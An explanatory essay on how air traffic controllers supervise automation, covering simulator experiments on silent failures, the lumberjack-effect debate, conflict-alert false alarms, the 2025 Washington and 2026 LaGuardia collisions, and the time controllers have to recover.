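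Each participant worked through three half-hour scenarios with ten conflicts in each. The automation handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and failed on the other six, two in each scenario. When it failed, the lower-degree version left the pair uncoloured and the higher-degree version left both aircraft at the same height. Neither version gave any warning, so the failures were silent, in the sense used here, until the aircraft breached the minimum separation and an alarm sounded.

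When participants resolved a conflict that the automation had failed on, those with the higher-degree automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average. The reported effect size of 0.46 standard deviations implies that individual response times varied much more than this, typically differing from their group's average by about 26 seconds. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the higher-degree automation would be slower about 63% of the time.

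The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the failed conflicts they resolved, but this doesn't rule out a real difference. Griffiths and colleagues observed a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, and by our calculation the true difference could be anywhere from zero to almost half a standard deviation.

The participants with the lower-degree automation also raised more false alarms, intervening on pairs that would have passed safely. They may therefore have been quicker partly because they had a lower threshold for calling something a conflict, and not only because they understood the traffic better. They were also in practice when the automation failed, because they had been judging pairs and resolving conflicts for the whole session. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had no group that worked the same scenarios by hand, so the 12.1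 seconds is the added delay from a higher degree of automation compared with a lower one, and the delay relative to manual control is unknown.

Every three minutes the simulation paused and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement on ten-point scales. When a participant's workload rose one point above her own average, she became 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next conflict that the automation missed. If this is a change in odds, as is usual in such models, someone who would normally resolve 70 per cent of the failures would resolve about 57 per cent. A one-point rise in fatigue made success 1.4 times less likely. These results are consistent with Parasuraman's engine-monitoring experiment, in which people missed failures when they had other tasks to do. They give little support to the idea that supervisors fail mainly because they have too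 little to do.

Trust is harder to interpret because its effects differed between two experiments with the same task. In the earlier one, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, found that people whose trust was already average or high responded more slowly when it rose further. In the 2025 experiment, a rise in trust had no effect on speed and made participants more likely to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed. The two samples were alike, and participants with the higher-degree automation were about equally fast and accurate in both. Performance was therefore similar across the experiments, but its relationship with trust was not. An air traffic service could not tell from these results which way to adjust its automation as controllers' trust in it changed.

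### The first failure

A participant who encounters six failures in ninety minutes learns that the automation misses things. Another experiment from the same laboratory, also published in 2025, kept participants from learning this by having the automation fail only once. It divided 192 participants into four groups. One group had only highlighting and another had only the automatic resolver, and in each case that tool failed. The other two groups had both tools. In one of them the resolver failed while the highlighting continued to work, and in the other both failed on the same conflict.

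Participants noticed the resolver's failure 23.6 seconds sooner when they also had working highlighting than when they had the resolver alone, and the share who missed it was 8 percentage points lower. When both tools failed together, the share who missed the failure was 15 points higher than with the resolver alone. The share was highest in the group that had only highlighting, 42 points above the group that had only the resolver.

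Each participant faced one failure, so each contributes a single hit or miss. If the four groups were the same size, each had 48 people. A difference of 8 points is then about four people, which could easily be luck, while 42 points is about twenty people, which luck could not easily explain.

The 42 points are surprising because highlighting is the lower degree of automation and should have kept people more involved. The experimenters concluded that participants had come to rely on the colours to decide where to look. A person with only highlighting still judges whether each coloured pair will conflict, which keeps her engaged, but she may have stopped searching among the uncoloured aircraft. A person with a resolver but no highlighting has no colours to guide her, so if she monitors the traffic at all, she has to check every aircraft.

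When highlighting missed a conflict in the six-failure experiment, participants did not overlook it significantly more often than when a resolver missed one, and they responded faster. The number of failures seems the most likely reason the two experiments disagree. Participants who had seen an uncoloured pair conflict in the first half-hour had good reason to check uncoloured pairs afterwards, while those in the single-failure experiment had no such reason before their only failure. Neither experiment varied the number of failures, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the single-failure experiment is the better guide to a mature tool in a real control room.

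Wickens has argued for years that the first automation failure is the worst because people do not expect it. In a 2021 talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, he described a study by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore of 48 people with air traffic control experience. They used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. After several blocks of correct advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into the path of a third. Participants kept aircraft apart less often on this first failure than when the aid was correct, but a display of the aircraft's heights made the drop considerably smaller.

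In the Australian failures, the tool missed a conflict but left the traffic as it was, and the supervisor had to notice the conflict without an alert. Trapsilawati's aid made a recommendation that solved the problem the supervisor was looking at but would create a new conflict, so the supervisor had to reject the advice.

### Whether skill helps

Bainbridge's argument about lost skills implies that people who are better at the manual task should also be better supervisors. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*. Participants first judged whether pairs of aircraft would conflict, by estimating which would reach a crossing point first and by how much. They then supervised automation that partly or fully handled conflicts for them. When it failed, those who had done better on the manual test intervened faster and more accurately.

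This result gives air traffic services a reason to keep controllers in practice, but skill left a substantial part of the variation unexplained. It also shows only that skilled people do better than less skilled ones. Showing that disuse is harmful would require following the same controllers for years as their skill declined.

In the 2025 experiment with 204 students, differences between one failure and another for the same person accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation in response times and 63 per cent of the variation in whether participants resolved a failed conflict. A supervisor who catches one failure in seconds may take a minute to catch the next. Selecting better supervisors could at most affect the remaining variation, which is between people.

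### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They concluded that as the degree of automation rises, people perform better and have less work while the automation functions, but they lose situation awareness and perform worse when it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

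To qualify, an experiment had to measure routine performance and either performance after a failure, situation awareness, or both. The evidence on failures may therefore come from fewer than 18 experiments. Wickens said in his NASA talk that the loss of awareness was statistically significant but weak, and that its correlation with the degree of automation did not prove causation. Few of the experiments used real operators in realistic workplaces.

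Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms in nuclear power plants, objected to this last point in particular. They had come to doubt the whole approach over a series of simulator studies that began in the 1990s, which they called a "road to disillusionment" in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned whether existing data could support decisions about complex workplaces, and asked why advice to designers depended so much on a model with doubtful predictive value.

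Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the model with professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. A computerised system helped them work through the procedures, with no automation in one condition and increasing degrees in three others. Higher degrees of automation did not lower the crews' workload or make them worse at dealing with a failure. Their situation awareness rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

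Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious is that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant did not close, but the system that helped the crews kept working. A working assistant would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve, or at least do no harm. In air traffic control, this would be like testing how controllers respond when a pilot flies to the wrong altitude while the conflict alert works perfectly.

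They also objected to the measure of awareness, which was based on operators' judgments of how important various readings were in a given situation. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, and in a failure she needs to know whether it is open. When the experimenters asked the crews whether they felt out of the loop, the crews' answers did follow the lumberjack pattern. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the trade-off that the model describes.

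The remaining objection was that eight crews in each condition might be too few. Suppose that automation slowed crews by as much as it slowed the Australian students, 0.46 standard deviations, and that a crew's results in two conditions were moderately correlated. An experiment that tested the same eight crews in both conditions would then find a significant difference only about one time in five. So finding no effect on failure detection is only weak evidence that there was none, although the small sample does not explain why awareness went up.

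Three of the four people who wrote the reply had also worked on the 2014 analysis, so they were defending their own model. Their first objection still seems decisive for automation failures. They conceded that they had too little data from real workplaces to know whether the effect extends there. They also acknowledged that one experiment in their own analysis, on routing drones, had gone against the model.

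The dispute is less open for air traffic control than for nuclear plants. Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment avoids the main complaint against each side, because its participants were working controllers and their aid did give wrong information. It suggests that professionals can also do worse with a failing aid than with none. But it had only one aid, so it did not test whether more automation is worse than less. The Australian experiments compared degrees of automation, but they used students, and their results conflict on which degree leads to more misses. It therefore seems reasonable to expect some loss when a tool fails, but not to assume that a tool is safe because it only highlights.

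### Late detection and net safety

These experiments measure how people respond once the automation has failed. A traffic service also needs to know whether more conflicts go unnoticed with the automation than without it. Automation can make people worse at responding to its failures and still reduce the total number of unnoticed conflicts.

Suppose unaided controllers miss 5 per cent of conflicts. An aid misses only 1 per cent, but its supervisor has come to rely on it and misses half of those. Out of 1,000 conflicts, the unaided controllers would miss 50. The aid would miss ten, and the supervisor would catch five of them, leaving five unnoticed. So the aid and supervisor together miss a tenth as many conflicts as unaided controllers, even though the supervisor is ten times as likely to miss a conflict when the aid fails as an unaided controller is on average.

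In general, if unaided people miss a share *u* of conflicts, the aid misses a share *a*, and the supervisor misses a share *s* of the ones the aid misses, then the aid reduces the number of unnoticed conflicts as long as

*a* × *s* < *u*

The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. All the figures are invented except the 20 per cent, which is the failure rate in the experiment with 204 students.

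| Arrangement | Unnoticed conflicts per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No aid, and the controller misses 5% | 50 |
| Aid misses 1%, supervisor misses half of those | 5 |
| Aid misses 1%, supervisor misses all of those | 10 |
| Aid misses 10%, supervisor misses half of those | 50 |
| Aid misses 20%, supervisor misses half of those | 100 |
| Aid misses 1% and creates a new conflict in resolving another 9%, supervisor misses half of both | 50 |

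Late detection alone can't reverse the result in this example, because even if the supervisor noticed all ten failures too late to act, that would still be better than 50. A 12-second delay often does no harm. It hardly matters when the aircraft are eight minutes apart, but it uses up much of the remaining time when they are forty seconds from losing separation.

A less reliable aid could reverse this. An aid that misses more than 10 per cent of conflicts makes things worse if its supervisor misses half of those. The simulated automation that failed on one conflict in five would easily exceed that threshold, which is one reason not to judge tools in service by the laboratory results. An aid that acts can also create conflicts, as Trapsilawati's would have done if participants had followed its advice.

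The calculation also treats all conflicts as equally dangerous. If the conflicts missed by both the aid and its supervisor were more than ten times as likely to end in a collision, the aid would do net harm even with these favourable numbers. This could happen if the aid and the radar labels used the same wrong height, because nothing on her screen would show the supervisor that the aid was wrong.

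A service might also use the aid to handle more traffic. If the number of conflicts grows with the number of pairs of aircraft, about three times as much traffic would produce ten times as many conflicts, cancelling the aid's benefit. Long before traffic tripled, the supervisor would probably be missing more than half of the failures, given how sharply misses rose when Metzger and Parasuraman increased the traffic from 11 aircraft to 17.

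The most important figure is the share that unaided people miss, and experiments do not give a stable value for it. The 5 per cent above may be far too low for a busy simulator. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* reports an en-route simulation in which 16 of 24 participants failed to resolve a conflict that the experimenters classed as easy, and 11 failed to resolve a difficult one. Participants who resolved the easy conflict looked at the two aircraft for an average total of 36 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for the others. Real controllers could not miss conflicts at anything like this rate without constantly losing separation, so we can't take the baseline for a control room from a simulator.

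Comparing the supervisor's 50 per cent miss rate to the unaided 5 per cent has another problem. The conflicts that an aid misses may be unusual, such as those involving a late change of height, and an unaided controller might miss many of them too. If she would have missed 40 per cent, relying on the aid accounts for only 10 of the supervisor's 50 percentage points. To measure the effect of relying on the aid, an experimenter has to give people the same conflict with and without it, as Metzger and Parasuraman did in 2005.

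### From the simulator to the control room

The Australian students had half an hour of practice at the manual task and five minutes of training on the automation. A qualified controller has years of experience and knows what normal traffic in her sector looks like, which should make her better at catching failures than the students were.

Other differences helped the students detect failures. They knew that this was their job, and in the larger experiment they met a failure about every fifteen minutes. Both Gawron's review and the calculation in the last section suggest that failures this frequent are easier to catch. Ninety minutes is also too short for skills to fade or for people to develop the habits that form over months of reliable service. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes even shorter sessions, in which participants used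 working high-level automation for eight minutes and ordinary tools for another eight before the automation returned with malfunctions.

Experimenters probably can't avoid making failures common. If a tool missed one conflict in 10,000 and a controller dealt with 30 conflicts per shift, she would encounter a failure about once every 333 shifts, or well over a year of work. To collect 100 responses at that rate, an experimenter would need more than 33,000 simulator shifts. Giving each participant one failure, as in the experiment with 192 people, is probably the best compromise, but even then the failure occurs within hours.

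Incidents in service can fill some of this gap. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain why aircraft over Sweden had lost separation in 2011 and 2012 although an automated conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggested that examining the possible conflicts the tool presents leaves controllers less time to search for conflicts themselves. If so, a tool can draw attention away from the rest of the traffic even when it works correctly, much as the coloured pairs seem to have done for the students.

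## Do alarms catch what the supervisor misses?

Bainbridge thought an audible alarm had to make up for the limits of human attention. Air traffic services have long had one, called a conflict alert, which sounds when a program predicts that two aircraft are about to come too close. Studies of American control centres found that most of these alerts give controllers no information they need, but found little sign that controllers have learned to ignore the important ones. Alarms can fail to help in other ways, as two recent fatal collisions show. Over Washington in January 2025, the alert sounded, but the controller did not give either crew the warning the situation called for. At New York's LaGuardia Airport in March 2026, no alert sounded.

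### How a conflict alert works

Conflict alerts come from the rule-based kind of software described in the first section. The program first builds a track for each aircraft by linking successive radar returns into a position, height, speed and direction. It then projects the tracks a short time ahead and applies its threshold. For the crossing pair in our earlier example, a program that looked two minutes ahead would not alert the controller until the airliners were about 27 miles apart. The controller could have predicted the conflict almost eight minutes before that.

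The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described the version in the Washington tower in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A tone sounds, the letters "CA" flash beside both aircraft on the radar screen, and the pair appears in a list in the corner. Three algorithms run in parallel, looking for conflicts between aircraft on straight paths, conflicts that involve a manoeuvre, and aircraft that are already close. The alert looks and sounds the same whichever one triggers it, so the controller has to judge how serious the conflict is.

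A longer look-ahead would give her more time, but it would also produce more false alerts, because aircraft turn and level off. Suppose she has told a climbing crew to level off 1,000 feet below another aircraft. A program that projects the climb forward without accounting for her instruction will predict a conflict that won't happen.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate alarm will give mostly false alerts if the event it detects is rare. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is a real conflict, and the alarm goes off in 99 per cent of real conflicts and 1 per cent of harmless situations. In 100,000 situations, it catches 99 of the 100 real conflicts but also gives 999 false alerts in the other 99,900. Only 99 of the 1,098 alerts, or about 9 per cent, are true.

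The table, in which all the figures are invented, shows what would improve this.

| Real conflicts | Share detected | False alarms in harmless situations | Alerts per 100,000 situations | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 1,098 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 1,099 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 199 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 1,010 | 1% |

Perfect detection hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, because nearly all alerts come from harmless situations. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth raises that share a great deal. Making the traffic safer lowers it. If controllers and planners prevent nine out of ten conflicts before they reach the program, nearly every remaining alert is false.

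A controller still has good reason to check alerts that are true only 9 per cent of the time. If missing a conflict is 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary check, checking is worthwhile as long as more than about one alert in 100 is true. Real systems can fall below that rate. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined the 315 conflict alerts that a system for West African upper airspace produced in 11 months, and expert reviewers judged 313 of them false. Controllers there should probably still have checked, because missing a conflict between airliners is presumably far worse than making 100 unnecessary checks, but it would be understandable if they expected every alert to be false.

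### Do false alerts teach controllers to ignore true ones?

Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and accident investigators had reason to suspect it. In 2006 the NTSB asked the FAA to redesign its conflict and low-altitude alerts to reliably capture controllers' attention. It cited 11 accidents since 2002 in which controllers had missed an alert or had not acted properly on it. Some controllers complained instead that the tones on one of the FAA's newer radar systems were too loud and disruptive even at the lowest setting.

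The FAA asked its human factors researchers to find out what controllers did when an alert sounded. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities with recordings of the controllers' radio calls. Controllers made no response to 62 per cent of the alerts in en-route centres and 44 per cent in the facilities that handle traffic near airports. When they did respond, they did so before the alert in 67 per cent of cases. About a third of the alerts were so short that either the controller must have dealt with the problem beforehand or it had resolved itself.

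From this, the researchers estimated that between 81 and 87 per cent of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which are correct according to the program's rules but give the controller no useful information. We can reproduce both figures by adding the alerts that got no response to those where the controller had acted before the alert. In en-route centres, for example, 62 per cent plus two-thirds of the remaining 38 per cent makes about 87 per cent. A year later, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), by the same researchers, used the lower figures of 62 and 44 per cent, which leave out the alerts where the controller had acted first.

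On either count, an alert that a controller wrongly ignored would be classed as a nuisance. The researchers checked for this and found that none of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get too close. This is reassuring, but the sample contained only about 300 unanswered conflict alerts. Even if 1 per cent of such alerts led to an error, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no errors in a sample that size.

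Wickens and his colleagues tested more directly whether the cry-wolf effect occurs in controllers. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) notes that false alarms make people respond less in health care and in the monitoring of technical systems. Their conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports on 497 alerts from five facilities. They used radar tracks to decide whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long this took, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

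Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. But facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert, as they had in the FAA's study. The two studies' figures are compatible because an alert about a real conflict is true but still a nuisance if the controller is already turning one of the aircraft.

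This is good evidence that false alerts had not made these controllers careless about conflicts in general. But there were only five facilities to compare, and they may have differed in traffic or experience in ways that hid an effect. More importantly, a controller who has already seen a conflict will resolve it whether or not she trusts the alarm, so the cry-wolf effect could do harm only when she has not noticed the conflict. Such cases seem to have been a minority in both studies. The NTSB's 11 accidents have the opposite bias because they include only cases that ended badly, and nobody counts the collisions that an alert prevented.

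The effect does appear in the laboratory. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task, similar to flying, while a traffic display warned them of conflicts. As false alerts became more common, the students complied with fewer alerts and did better at the tracking task. Ignoring alerts may benefit a busy controller in the same way. But a controller can usually check an alert against the rest of the traffic picture at a glance, which may be why the field results were better. People can probably learn from false alerts to ignore true ones, but the best evidence from working controllers does not show this happening.

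### Washington, January 2025: the alert sounded

The alerting systems in the two collisions applied fixed rules to data from radar and other sensors, and neither was a learned model. Both accidents also had causes other than the alerts, and better alarms might not have prevented either.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac River past Reagan National Airport, on a route that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. An American Airlines regional jet was coming from the south to land on a different runway. The controller, who was spacing out his arrivals, asked the jet's crew to circle to runway 33 instead. He was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, a job that two controllers could have shared. Helicopters used a separate radio frequency, so the two crews could hear him but not each other.

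About two minutes before the collision, when the aircraft were 6.5 nautical miles apart, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. Because of poor reception, they did not hear the word "circling". The instructor on board said that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot takes responsibility for seeing and avoiding the other aircraft. The controller approved the request. The jet was one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south in the dark, and the instructor may have been looking at another one.

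The controller then turned to other traffic. In the last two minutes before the collision, he exchanged 29 radio transmissions with the aircraft on his frequencies, and the number of those aircraft rose to 12. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026), a presentation to the NTSB's board, reports that the conflict alert began 26 seconds before the two aircraft collided, when they were 1.6 miles apart.

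Six seconds later the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. The alert is audible behind his voice on the recording. Three seconds after that he told them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction. The instructor said again that he had an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller approved it again when the two aircraft were 0.84 nautical miles apart. He was talking to another airliner's crew when the two aircraft collided about 300 feet above the river, killing all 67 people on board.

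An FAA order requires controllers to issue a safety alert when aircraft are dangerously close. This radio warning gives the position of the other aircraft and, where feasible, an instruction such as "turn left" that ends with the word "immediately". The controller did not issue an alert to either crew. The NTSB concluded that if he had, either crew could have acted at once to avoid the collision.

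He called the helicopter six seconds after the alarm began, so it would be wrong to say he ignored it. But he recalled noticing the conflict during his scan, so we can't tell whether the alarm prompted him. His mistake was to ask a question instead of giving an order. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), in which the Board's chairwoman presented its analysis to Congress, offers two explanations. One is workload, because asking a question takes less thought than issuing a safety alert, for which he would have had to work out the direction and distance of the traffic and choose a manoeuvre. The other is expectation, because visual separation had worked many times at this airport and the instructor had just said he could see the jet.

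The alarm did little to correct that expectation. Controllers at the tower said they often heard alerts, including for aircraft on diverging paths and for conflicts they had already dealt with. Five alerts occurred in the last 18 minutes, and tones were audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the last half-hour. In a presentation on human performance, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wilson (2026) called desensitisation a concern. The concern is reasonable, but the Board did not establish that earlier alerts had dulled this controller's response, and the six seconds are some evidence that they had not. The sameness of the alerts seems a better explanation, because he got the same tone and flashing letters for the most dangerous conflict of the night as for a pair of aircraft that were moving apart.

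The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts more noticeable and meaningful according to the severity of the conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended graded alerts in 2007, more than 18 years earlier. Grading should help, but perhaps less in Washington than elsewhere, because visual separation has no minimum distance and helicopters there regularly flew close to arriving aircraft. A system that grades conflicts by distance and closing speed does not account for whether a pilot is looking at the right aircraft, so it might give its most urgent warning on many routine flights.

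Other people in the tower heard the alert or could have heard it. The assistant controller, whose main duty was to watch for conflicts, was writing down helicopter movements when it sounded. The operations supervisor did not remember it. He had been working for more than four hours, over two of them as supervisor, and the rules that guarantee breaks for controllers did not cover him. The NTSB blamed reduced alertness, which it attributed to his long time on duty and his "complacency". It had independent evidence for time on duty as a cause, including a simulated control room study in which participants took longer to notice complex events after more than 90 minutes of work. It inferred complacency mainly from what he had failed to notice, which is the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to.

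In the jet's cockpit, a separate collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic. Traffic." about 19 seconds before the collision. The crew were trained to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre on this warning alone. Below a certain height, the system does not give its stronger warning, an instruction to climb or descend. If the crew were listening to the controller, they also heard him tell the helicopter about two seconds later to pass behind the jet, which would have reassured them.

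The NTSB placed most of the responsibility elsewhere. It said the probable cause was the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route or act on earlier warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. It also named as causes the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet and the tower team's loss of situation awareness under a high workload, which led to the missing safety alerts. The Board also blamed the Army's failure to tell pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be, which led the crew to fly above the route's maximum altitude.

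### LaGuardia, March 2026: no alert

At 11:37 pm on 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The truck was the first of seven emergency vehicles heading to an airliner that had declared an emergency near a terminal. One of the two controllers in the tower was coordinating the emergency, so the other was giving instructions on both the runway and ground frequencies. He had about 18 years' experience. He had been in position for only 42 minutes, so a long watch is unlikely to explain the collision.

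The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives most of the times in the table. The seconds in the second column are based on an assumed collision time of 23:37:24, because the report places the collision roughly two seconds after 23:37:22.

| Time | Seconds before collision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | 137 | The controller clears the jet to land |
| 23:36:51 | 33 | Red warning lights come on where the taxiway meets the runway; the truck is stopped about 460 feet away |
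| 23:37:04 | 20 | The controller clears the vehicles to cross; the jet is about 130 feet up and 4,400 feet from the crossing |
| 23:37:07 | 17 | The truck's crew reads back the clearance and starts moving |
| 23:37:12 | 12 | The controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then immediately tells the truck to stop |
| 23:37:17 | 7 | The jet's main wheels touch down; the truck has passed the holding line at about 24 mph |
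| 23:37:20 | 4 | The controller tells the truck to stop again; it is just over 100 feet from the runway at about 29 mph |
| 23:37:21 | 3 | The red lights go out |
| 23:37:24 | 0 | The jet hits the truck |

Press accounts differ from the preliminary report on when the first call to stop came. Two days after the accident, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that it came nine seconds before the collision and one second before touchdown. The preliminary report puts the taxi instruction at 23:37:12 and says only that the call to stop followed immediately. If the taxi instruction took about three seconds to say, the two accounts nearly agree. The first call therefore probably came between nine and twelve seconds before the collision.

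The controller noticed the danger without help from an alarm, within about twelve seconds of clearing the truck to cross. But the truck kept accelerating. One of its crew heard "stop stop stop" on the radio without knowing who it was for, perhaps because the controller had just been speaking to an aircraft. The crew member understood only when he heard the call addressed to Truck 1, and then noticed that the truck was already on the runway.

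The tower's ASDE-X system displays traffic on the airport surface and warns controllers when it predicts a collision. It combines radar with signals from transponders, which aircraft and some vehicles carry to identify themselves and help sensors locate them. None of the seven vehicles had one. They were standing close together, and their radar returns kept merging and separating, so the system could not reliably track any of them. At the time of the accident, it showed two targets for the seven vehicles. Without a track for the truck, the system could not predict its collision with the jet.

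Insurance Journal's *NTSB Cites LaGuardia's Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (2026) reported that the system "failed to activate", but it seems to have been working as designed and unable to track the vehicles involved. Technicians had done its weekly maintenance the day before, and the preliminary report describes no fault in the equipment. According to FOD News, federal regulators had pointed out the tracking gap a year earlier.

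ASDE-X also controls the red lights in the pavement, and those worked. It needs to track only the approaching aircraft to switch them on, and the jet had a transponder. The lights were red when the controller cleared the truck to cross and stayed red until the truck reached the edge of the runway. The system turns them off two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches each crossing. The truck's crew followed the tower's clearance even though the red lights in front of them contradicted it. The NTSB has not said why, and its case page, updated on 23 April 2026, lists only preliminary information and no probable cause. The controller's clearance, not the lack of an alert, put the truck on the runway. He gave it after a blocked radio call and during an emergency that occupied his only colleague.

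The failure at LaGuardia was silent, like the one our controller faced when her conflict-prediction tool was using an old height. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the display showed controllers which vehicles the alarm could not protect. They could have noticed that it showed two targets instead of the seven they expected, but only by checking it against the radio calls or the view from the window, at night and while dealing with an emergency.

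In the invented example, when the program can track every vehicle and stays quiet, the chance of a real conflict falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 99,000, so a controller can sensibly rely on its silence. If it can't track one of the vehicles, its silence provides no information about that vehicle, and the chance is still one in 1,000. That is about 99 times as high as she has reason to think, and she can't distinguish the two cases by the alarm, which is silent in both. A marker on the display for targets without a reliable track would at least show her where silence is uninformative, although vehicles that the radar has merged into one target might still go unmarked.

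## How much time does a supervisor have, and must the failure be understood first?

The controller at LaGuardia noticed the danger without an alarm, but his first call to stop came only about ten seconds before the collision. Controllers of cruising aircraft usually have minutes to respond. Whether a late response does harm depends on how much time the supervisor has and what she must do in that time, which may include working out what has failed.

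### The time budget

An intervention has several steps. A sign of the failure appears, and the supervisor notices it, judges what is causing it and chooses an action. She then sends an instruction and hears the acknowledgement, and the vehicle responds. People sometimes take these steps in a different order, but each one uses time. She prevents the harm only if

time to notice + time to judge + time to choose + time to send + time for the vehicle to respond ≤ time from the first sign to the harm

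A supervisor can do little to shorten the time needed to send an instruction or for the vehicle to respond, so we subtract both from the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the harm. The remainder is her time budget, which ends at the last moment when intervention can still prevent harm. She has to notice the failure, judge it and choose what to do within that time.

Suppose two airliners at the same altitude are flying straight towards each other at 480 knots each, so they close at 16 nautical miles a minute. The conflict-prediction tool has failed silently, so the controller's first sign of trouble is the traffic itself, which becomes visible when the aircraft are 80 miles apart. They will breach the 5-mile minimum after closing 75 miles, which takes about 4.7 minutes.

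The table compares this with a truck that starts towards a runway when a landing aircraft is one mile from the crossing and travelling at 140 knots. The times for sending and responding are invented. For the airliners, they allow the crew 20 seconds to begin a descent and 40 seconds to lose 1,000 feet.

| | Head-on airliners | Truck at a runway |
|---|---|---|
| First sign to harm | 281 seconds | 26 seconds |
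| Sending the instruction and hearing the reply | 15 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Vehicle's response | 60 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Time budget | 206 seconds | 16 seconds |

A delay of 23.6 seconds, like the one in the Australian single-failure experiment, brings the airliners about 6.3 miles closer together and uses 11 per cent of the time the controller has to act. At the runway, the same delay is longer than the time available.

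The time available depends as much on the aircraft's relative directions as on the distance between them. If one airliner were overtaking the other by 40 knots, closing the same 75 miles would take almost two hours. The 5-mile minimum also gives less protection when aircraft meet head-on, because closing at 16 miles a minute, they would collide only 19 seconds after breaching it.

The National Research Council argued in 1998 that the effect of an automation failure on safety depends on how far the available time exceeds the time people need to recover. It also warned policymakers that a model based on median response times can have very different implications from one based on the slowest. Suppose the time controllers take to notice, judge and choose is normally distributed, with a mean of 120 seconds and a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The average response to the head-on pair then leaves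 86 seconds to spare, but about 8 per cent of responses come too late. If every response took 23.6 seconds longer, the average one would still leave about a minute to spare, but about 15 per cent would come too late.

Automation can reduce this margin in two ways. *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004), a report for Eurocontrol, describes a trade-off that Wickens proposed in 1999. More automation makes people slower to recover, for the reasons already discussed. Air traffic services also adopt automation to fit more aircraft into the same airspace, which leaves less time to recover. Wickens's model is hypothetical and assumes that services do use automation this way.

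### Acting without a diagnosis

The controller does not need to know why her tool missed the head-on pair. The labels on the screen show the correct heights and positions, so telling one crew to descend 1,000 feet will separate the aircraft whatever the software did wrong.

Shorrock and Straeter found that the controller interprets a failure, while engineers, who monitor the equipment from their own control room, diagnose the cause and repair it. Interpreting the failure means judging what is happening, how dangerous it is and whether the controller can still rely on the equipment. Accident and near-miss data show that people do not always interpret or diagnose a problem before they start to deal with it.

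Even a total loss of radar can be manageable without a diagnosis, because the loss is obvious and the response is the same whatever the cause. At one European centre, the radar pictures would freeze and a yellow cross would appear over them. The controllers would restrict new traffic, hand over their aircraft to neighbouring units as fast as possible, and use the written record of each flight to keep the remaining aircraft apart.

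One centre decides when to switch to manual operation by how long a failure has lasted, not by what caused it. When its flight-data system fails, the system often restores itself in less than a minute. If it has not recovered after six minutes, the centre declares manual operation. This rule avoids a disruptive switch for a brief fault and stops people from waiting indefinitely for an explanation.

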